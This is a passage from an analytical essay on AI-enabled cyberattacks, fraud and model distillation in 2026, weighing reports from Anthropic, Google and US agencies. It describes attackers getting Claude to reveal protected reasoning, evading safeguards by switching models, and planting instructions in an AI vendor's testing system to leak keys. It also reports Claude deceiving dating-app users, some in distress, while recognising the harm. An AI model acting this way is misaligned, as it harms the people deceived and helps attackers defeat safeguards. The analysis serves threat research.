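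AI may save spies even more work when they read the stolen material. GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data, far more than a few people could read. mbgsec points out that spies can tolerate errors in this work better than most businesses can. A company that has AI search its contracts for a legal risk needs it to find every instance, but a spy who finds half of the valuable documents in a stolen archive has still done well. Invented findings are a bigger problem than missed ones, since an analyst may waste days on a document that does not exist.

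Nobody has measured how much of these groups' success depended on AI, and intelligence services do not take part in uplift trials. The number of victims is a poor substitute for that measurement because attackers might have succeeded without AI. Midnight Blizzard might have stolen the same drone software with a larger staff, and Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

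### Why a skilled attack no longer points to a state

Investigators used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was probably behind it, because few people outside governments could write their own malware, find zero-days and run long campaigns against dozens of organisations. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation, and GTG-10007 illustrates why. An investigator who knew only its targets and its zero-day research might well have suspected a professional intelligence unit rather than undergraduates.

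Another invented example shows how quickly the clue can lose its value. Suppose there are 100 state hacking groups and 10,000 other groups, and that half of the state groups but only one in a thousand of the others can run a highly skilled campaign. Then 50 state groups and 10 others have the skill, and if they are all equally active, a skilled campaign comes from a state about five times in six. If AI then lets one in fifty of the other groups run such a campaign, 200 of them have the skill, and a skilled campaign comes from a state only one time in five, even though the states are as dangerous as before.

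Anthropic's claim that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state and criminal groups is too strong. States can also recruit people inside a target, intercept communications, protect their hackers from arrest and wait years for a result, and a chatbot provides none of these. And we can't tell from a selection of notable cases how many ordinary criminals have become as sophisticated as state groups.

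Investigators still have other clues, such as the choice of victims, the reuse of equipment from earlier attacks, and the operators' language and working hours. Some of these are easy to fake, since a criminal can work Moscow office hours and a Russian officer can write in Chinese. A mistake could lead a government to impose sanctions or retaliate against the wrong country, and greater doubt makes it easier for a state to deny an attack it ordered.

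AI companies, however, can learn things about attackers that victims cannot. Anthropic learned that a member of GTG-10007 was a student with a job interview coming up, presumably because he or a colleague had told Claude. So as long as attackers use monitored services, AI may make it easier for the company that runs the model to identify them, though harder for their victims.

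## Criminals and lone attackers: data theft, fraud and 832 banned accounts

Criminals and political activists have begun to use AI agents much as the spies did. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes data thefts by suspected members of a well-known criminal group, a one-person campaign against European political parties, and a network of dating apps on which about three in four profiles were run by software.

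In June 2026 Anthropic also published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking. The study bears on a key claim in the argument from bad actors, that AI closes the gap between skilled attackers and everyone else.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several groups of accounts that it suspects were used by affiliates. Each group had its own tools and habits, but Anthropic thinks they belonged to the same overall operation.

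One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had accidentally left in the code. These credentials, together with others stolen from programmers, gave the affiliate a way into most of the victims Anthropic could confirm. AI may have contributed little to the scale of the search, since the affiliate ran an existing search program on ten cloud computers, which a competent criminal could have done before chatbots were available.

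AI seems to have helped the thieves more once they were inside a company's systems. Another affiliate broke into an online software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations. The same affiliate then collected login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. Thieves used to have to spend time learning how each company arranged its systems. These operators gave the AI a goal, such as finding customer records, and left it to work out where the records were. Anthropic says that very often the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

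Other victims lost more. The thieves took over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic reports, without confirming it, the thieves' claim that they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

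In one case the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the group's attacks took before it used AI, and skilled human intruders can be quick too. Criminals were stealing passwords, extorting companies and breaking into large firms through their suppliers long before they had AI agents.

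### One person against European political parties

In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacker ran the campaign for a month using stolen access to AI models.

Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had got into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Other victims lost lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them children.

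The hacker combined this material with tens of millions of entries from other breaches, including national health numbers and data from the justice system, and built anonymous websites where anyone could look up by name people connected with the targeted political movement. Activists have published stolen data about their opponents for many years, but it is less common for one person to carry out the break-ins, write the attack tools and build a properly engineered search engine for the data.

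The hacker also used Claude to write an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack worked against at least four victims. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, but the two are compatible if "technique" means a general kind of attack, since a new flaw can come from a familiar kind of mistake. Even so, an organisation that had installed every available update would still have had this flaw in its website.

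### Dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

GTG-15001, an app studio in China, ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy virtual coins once they used up their allowance of matches and messages.

Claude could not make live video calls, so the studio paid real people to make them and to follow users on social media, which made the apps look authentic. It mixed these workers' profiles in with the AI ones. Huxiu's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026) describes this as a new division of labour, in which software keeps up the relationship and a human appears only to prove that a real person is there.

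Fake profiles and the paid writers behind them are much older than chatbots, but AI has made the writing cheaper. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or 169,000 a day. If Claude wrote all of them, and a human writer can manage one a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers. In 2025 Anthropic had found a much smaller service that helped other scammers write dating messages. In *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, Shivam finds the same pattern throughout Anthropic's report, with AI and a few people doing what used to take a team.

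Claude's safeguards did little to stop the scheme. Anthropic says the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the money was visible within a conversation. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the instructions also told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these exchanges were with users who had revealed a serious illness or acute distress.

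### The 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work at Anthropic, studied a broader group of hackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They took 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, to classify what the users had asked Claude to do. They found 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

Two-thirds of the users (560 accounts) had Claude help them prepare an attack by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it at a later stage, to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

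Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Many traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components instead, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them because they didn't want to overlook a beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident, or a determined attacker whose victims nobody has found yet.

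To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose each of the three components runs from 0 to 10 and all count equally. Both methods below convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Account | User | Model's contribution | Damage | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who makes a dangerous program by accident | 0 | 9 | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| Determined attacker with no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
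| Moderate attacker who does moderate damage | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 22 |

Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate. But because the score is a sum, a high score doesn't predict that an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and two accounts with the same score may have done very different amounts of harm.

### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that hackers are using AI for riskier work and that more of them are using it.

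The study offers no good evidence for the second conclusion. Its percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic selected because it had enough detail about what their users did. The number of such accounts depends on how many investigations Anthropic completed as well as how many hackers there were.

The rise in risk is harder to dismiss, but better detection may explain part of it, as Guru and colleagues admit. There were about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half, and about 128 in the second. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier users, compared with low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in six months, but Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, at about the time the second half began, which gave it a strong reason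 to look harder for people who used Claude in live attacks.

Claude also became more capable during the year. The score includes the model's contribution, so a hacker who made the same requests in both halves could score higher in the second half because Claude did more of the work. This is a real change in what AI does for criminals, but it needn't mean that they are attacking more people.

The changes in technique were much smaller than the change in scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent, and requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. These changes fit the claim that hackers are using AI at later stages of an attack. However, even a modest change can move many accounts from "low" to "medium" if their scores were already close to the line.

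### Does AI close the skill gap?

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that AI can now carry out techniques inside a network for less sophisticated users that were once restricted to people with the necessary knowledge. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

Guru and colleagues also compared each user's technical skill with their risk score, leaving skill out of the score to avoid counting it twice. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this shows that about 8 per cent of the variation in one measure is associated with variation in the other, so these users' skill is a weak predictor of the rest of their risk score.

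We would expect this result if AI had closed most of the gap, but it could have other causes. Guru and colleagues have no comparable figure for hackers who worked without AI, so nobody can tell whether the correlation used to be higher. The number of techniques is also a poor measure of success, because a beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them. And Anthropic has to infer users' skill from what they do with Claude, so it probably misjudges some of them, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

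The way Anthropic selected the accounts could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 beginners and 100 experts try to use Claude for hacking, and that 10% of the beginners and 80% of the experts get far enough to leave a detailed record. A study of those records would include 100 beginners and 80 experts, all of whom had got quite far. Skill would seem to matter little among them, even though experts were eight times as likely as beginners to get that far.

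Anthropic also can't see people who use other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts that AI is making skill less of a barrier to attackers. But its *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) warns that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data would understate what they do. There is some evidence that attackers do this. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese group that ran its own model on computers it had broken into, and ynet's *גוגל* reports that attackers make wide use of the Chinese model DeepSeek-Coder. If the best hackers avoid Claude, they are missing from the "most skilled" group in Anthropic's study, and the gap between its top and bottom groups will look too small.

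None of the three cases clearly involves a beginner either. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and the dating-app studio employed professional developers. Anthropic presents GTG-50029 as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but it has not shown what this person could do without AI, and they may already have been a good programmer.

AI could also help beginners enormously without closing their gap with experts. If it lets a beginner rob ten organisations instead of one, and an expert a hundred instead of ten, the expert still robs ten times as many. Guru and colleagues expect that scaffolding will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Building good scaffolding takes skill, although beginners can download other people's.

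The evidence supports the claim that AI lets people attempt, and sometimes carry out, attacks they couldn't have managed alone, but not that skill has stopped mattering. Even this limited effect is bad for victims, because there are far more beginners than experts.

### What Google and the FBI have seen

Google can check part of this with separate evidence. It sees how people misuse its Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims, whichever model the attackers used. Google also sells AI products for defence and promotes them alongside its findings.

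Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an example, a program called exploit_agent that Google's analysts found on a server an attacker had left open to the internet. When a software maker released a fix, the program identified the flaw being fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it with no human involved. The configuration file had comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

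This changed quickly. In September Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November Google still had not described a fully autonomous attack, but it expects sophisticated ones within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. exploit_agent automated one part of an attack and targeted flaws the software's makers had already fixed, so organisations that installed the fixes quickly would have been safe from it.

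John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Anthropic says much the same, but there are exceptions. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw, which Google believed the group had developed with AI, according to ITmedia's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け*.

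The FBI gave the clearest government statement on the skill gap on 13 November, when it warned about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to break into networks and that attackers have used since at least August. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports. The FBI hears from victims and does not sell AI, so its warning usefully supports Anthropic's claim. But the warning describes what ARTEX makes possible and does not include figures on how many of its users were beginners or how many of them succeeded.

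Unskilled hackers have been running other people's attack programs since at least the 1990s, so ARTEX should be compared with those older tools. The older programs mostly repeated fixed steps, while ARTEX and similar programs adjust to what they find. The newer programs still look for simple flaws, and Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

Some of Google's other findings suggest that inexperienced attackers still make mistakes when they use AI. In October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, repaired two flaws. People then published hundreds of AI-written attacks that targeted those flaws but did not work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners in biology had trouble noticing a model's mistakes. Hackers should find mistakes easier to notice, because they can test a program in minutes, but many of those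 who published the attacks had evidently not tested them or could not tell that they had failed. The failed attacks still took up defenders' time, because security specialists had to check each one.

Some attackers were also careless. The operator of exploit_agent left the server open, and the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a computer used in the attacks. AI may help people break in more than it helps them avoid getting caught. However, investigators mostly find careless attackers, so these cases may not be representative.

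Statistics on software flaws are hard to interpret. Google counted an average of 8 attacks a month on zero-days in 2025, 11 a month in 2026, and 22 in August 2026, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. If the average for 2026 covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9, so most of the increase comes from a single month. Mishcon de Reya cites a larger rise from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. AI may well have contributed, but the figure doesn't distinguish attackers who used AI from those who did not.

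### How much victims have lost

If AI has made criminals much more effective, their victims should be losing more, but the published figures are too incomplete to show whether they are. Anthropic does not report how much ShinyHunters' victims paid or how much users of the dating apps spent. It does report that a different criminal group sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data taken from one victim, but it doesn't report that anyone paid.

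Google's report has the firmest numbers, but they cover only thieves who run up AI bills on a victim's account. According to Help Net Security, the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. These victims lost money because AI is expensive to run, so the figures are little help in judging whether AI makes other thefts more profitable.

Police statistics on fraud and hacking would not settle the matter either, even if total losses were rising steeply. A victim usually can't tell whether a thief who used a stolen password had help from an AI agent. Some victims, such as users who believed that a Claude persona was a real person, don't know they are victims and so have no reason to report a crime. Total losses also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as changes in the number of people who shop or bank online.

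A better test might be who gets attacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small charity brings a criminal $200 on average but takes $500 worth of work, so a sensible criminal leaves it alone. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $50, the same attack makes a profit of $150, and so do attacks on thousands of similar organisations. Anthropic expects this effect. It argues that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves the possible payoffs about the same, so previously marginal targets become worth attacking. If that is right, the number of small victims should grow faster than the total amount stolen, and police or insurers could look for this in their records without knowing which criminals used AI.

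Financial losses also don't measure all of the harm. GTG-50029 published people's political affiliations next to data that could help a stranger identify them. The people in that search engine may not have lost any money, but they cannot make the information private again.

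## How capabilities spread: copied models, open weights and stolen access

The more people can use a strong model, the more likely one of them will misuse it. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly copying Claude's abilities through distillation on a very large scale. If the accusation is right, a rival can get part of what a frontier developer spent years building by asking its model millions of questions and training on the answers.

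### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds.

The operators wanted the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write out before answering a hard problem. Anthropic tries to keep the full text from anyone who might train a rival model on it, but the operators added a fixed instruction to every request that got Claude to include its reasoning in the answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another pool.

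Anthropic had given a different count in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which the company reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those fell in May and early June, more than 120 million exchanges from the later count remain for the following eight weeks, about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later traced more of its traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic does not say which, or why the two reports give such different numbers of accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it must be hard to assign each exchange to a company.

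### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. A developer that owns both models can train the weaker one, the student, to match the probabilities of the stronger one, the teacher. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text, so it trains the student to find that text likely. For a request *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the student's parameters *θ* are adjusted to reduce the loss

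*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1 per cent, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at 50 per cent. Over many examples the student picks up the teacher's habits, such as testing a program before declaring it finished. Written-out reasoning is valuable because it contains the intermediate steps that a bare answer leaves out.

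The method needs little data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. The campaign attributed to Alibaba produced about 14,000 times as many exchanges, though not every exchange becomes a useful example.

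A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, and the phone maker Xiaomi both used Claude to grade answers. A student model trained on those grades can improve without copying Claude's wording.

Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that it is much less useful for pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. So a company that distils Claude still needs a good base model and a lot of chips. It also doesn't get Anthropic's classifiers, and if it wants its own model to refuse dangerous requests, it has to train the model to do so.

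A student model can still beat its teacher at some tasks. The blog dualuse tested GLM 5.1, a Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten break-in scenarios, and it did better than Opus 4.6. This is one tester's result, but it isn't surprising, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system has worked. Developers can therefore keep training the student by trial and error after it has learned what it can from the teacher.

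### What Z.ai could and couldn't copy

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

Anthropic's account suggests that Z.ai was trying to improve its model's hacking skills. It says that before the release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking exercises from public data about software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says the researchers had tried Fable first, but its cyber safeguards made the answers much less useful, so they switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Both accounts could be partly true, since Z.ai might have aimed for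 better hacking skills and still been surprised by how much they improved.

If Anthropic is right, safeguards can protect a capability from copying as well as from direct misuse, because a student model can't be trained on answers that the original model refuses to give. But Z.ai turned to a less protected model, so this protection is limited by the weakest safeguards among the leading developers. Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, distilling general reasoning helped a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was. If it is large, blocking dangerous topics will slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but not stop it.

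### Accusations, denials and interests

The US government broadly supports the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

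The advisory describes what Alibaba did in late 2025, so it can't be used to check the main case. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but the dating mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

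China's Commerce Ministry replied that the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Straits Times reported that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba had not responded to the state-owned Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September.

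Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes. But Lin reports that OpenAI also disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI is a second source of evidence, but like Anthropic, it competes with Moonshot.

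Anthropic has a lot of money at stake, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap models with similar abilities could undercut it. In its June letter to two senators, sent on the eve of a hearing, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs, close loopholes in chip controls and make it easier for American labs to share information, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The outlet also reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying lyrics to train Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. These cases make Anthropic an awkward advocate for the rights of people whose work ends up in training data, but they have little bearing on whether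 Alibaba ran the accounts.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. In an investigation carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice, including at Alibaba. Covertly collecting answers through fake accounts is a more serious charge than using a few thousand answers in a published study, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the American companies and agencies.

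It is much harder to say how far distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. One test would be to stop the copying and see how much progress slows. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reported that Chinese developers faced delays, but the US had tightened its chip rules at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the crackdown on distillation.

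The countermeasures can also hurt honest customers. The agencies recommend giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). One suggested warning sign is use with no idle periods, which could also describe a legitimate company running AI agents overnight. If such a company were wrongly suspected, it might never find out why its results had got worse.

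### Other ways to get a strong model

Distillation is one of several ways an attacker can obtain a strong model. These methods differ in what the attacker gets and in whether the developer can do anything about it afterwards.

| Route | What the attacker gets | Developer's safeguards | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same skills | Don't carry over | It can stop further copying |
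| Open release | A complete model, usually behind the frontier | Removable | No |
| Theft of weights | The frontier model itself | Removable | No |
| Reseller or stolen key | Use of the frontier model | Still apply | Yes, by closing the account |

Theft of weights would be the worst of these for the developer. A model's weights are a set of files, and a thief who copied them would have an exact copy of the model, even one the developer had judged too dangerous to release. The thief would still need computers to run it, which a state or large company could supply more easily than a small criminal group. Distillation takes months and produces an imperfect copy, whereas a successful theft would immediately erase the developer's lead on that model.

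Many Chinese users reach American models through resellers called "transfer stations", which create accounts under false identities and pass users' requests along. Some of these services save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only American models, presumably to collect the conversations.

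Other companies passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic says Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests over ten days from people who thought they were using Kimi, and that DeepSeek did something similar. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic bars users in China, but this one apparently reached Claude without trying to. An American company might therefore be reading the requests of an attacker who thinks he is using a private Chinese service.

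Resellers can also cheat their buyers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold discounted access to "Claude" but gave customers a different model. Its software also stole customers' logins for real Claude accounts, and the group sold those logins to other resellers.

A criminal who steals a key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide his activity among the owner's. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives access to the model but not a copy of it, and the developer can end that access once it notices the theft, but one hacker was able to rob several European political organisations in a month.

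The most ambitious attempt came from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused the system to reveal the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The group then used similar methods against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic says they all failed.

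This failure is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic would have reason to play down a success. The group was in a hurry and reused one method with small changes, while a spy agency could spend a year on a single employee. It is also worrying that the group went after vendors and evaluators because some of them get early access to models. Outside testing is one of the main safeguards against releasing a dangerous model, but each tester with early access is another target from which someone might steal the model.

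### How far behind are open models?

Researchers estimate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored about as well as a given open-weight model on the same tests, then counting the months between the two releases. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch usually makes such comparisons with an index that combines many benchmarks, so it measures general ability rather than dangerous skills.

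Government estimates bear more directly on misuse. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models on general and cyber tests. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of the cyber gap in July 2026 and found that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model it had tested. Its estimates of the gap varied with the type of task. The most recent comparison is in a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report cites an American developer that the foreword does not name, which had tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model.

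| Source and subject | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, other cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| House committee, building attacks | Zhipu's newest model (reported September 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 5 months |

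These numbers are close enough to support a rough estimate of four to seven months, but several of them are based on the same open model. A developer can also train a model to score highly on well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practice.

The lag can vary a great deal even within hacking. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified, comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model about two months older. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78.0, and in six hours it completed 130 attack-development tasks to Mythos 5's 247. On these figures, the lag was at most about two months for finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 had not caught up in exploiting them.

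Even a perfect estimate of the gap would describe only the past. Open developers take turns in the lead. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at developing attacks, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. If the leading companies keep more of their best models private, the gap between public models may widen or shrink for reasons unrelated to how fast other developers learn.

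### The case against open release

The main objection to open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out any classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for Zhipu's model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that this doesn't hinder people who host the model themselves. Even with its original safeguards, the model would help develop attacks on software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

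A developer also can't make people delete an open-weight model once thousands have downloaded it. Luca Righetti's case for tolerating a few months of somewhat higher risk therefore doesn't apply to open weights.

As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill and used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but far too short for most organisations to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with very few restrictions. The article also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Brockman has a commercial interest in the issue because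 OpenAI sells access to closed models.

Criminals had also noticed the earlier model, GLM-5.2. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get the model to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The House committee presents this as an early warning. An attacker with a stolen Claude key might have caused the same losses, but Anthropic could at least have cut off the key.

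### The case for open release, and the marginal risk

Defenders want these models for some of the same reasons. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work approaching the frontier. A hospital can run such a model inside its own network, without sending details of its own security weaknesses to another company or waiting for approval under a trusted-access scheme. The hospital also won't lose the model if a foreign government orders the developer to cut off customers.

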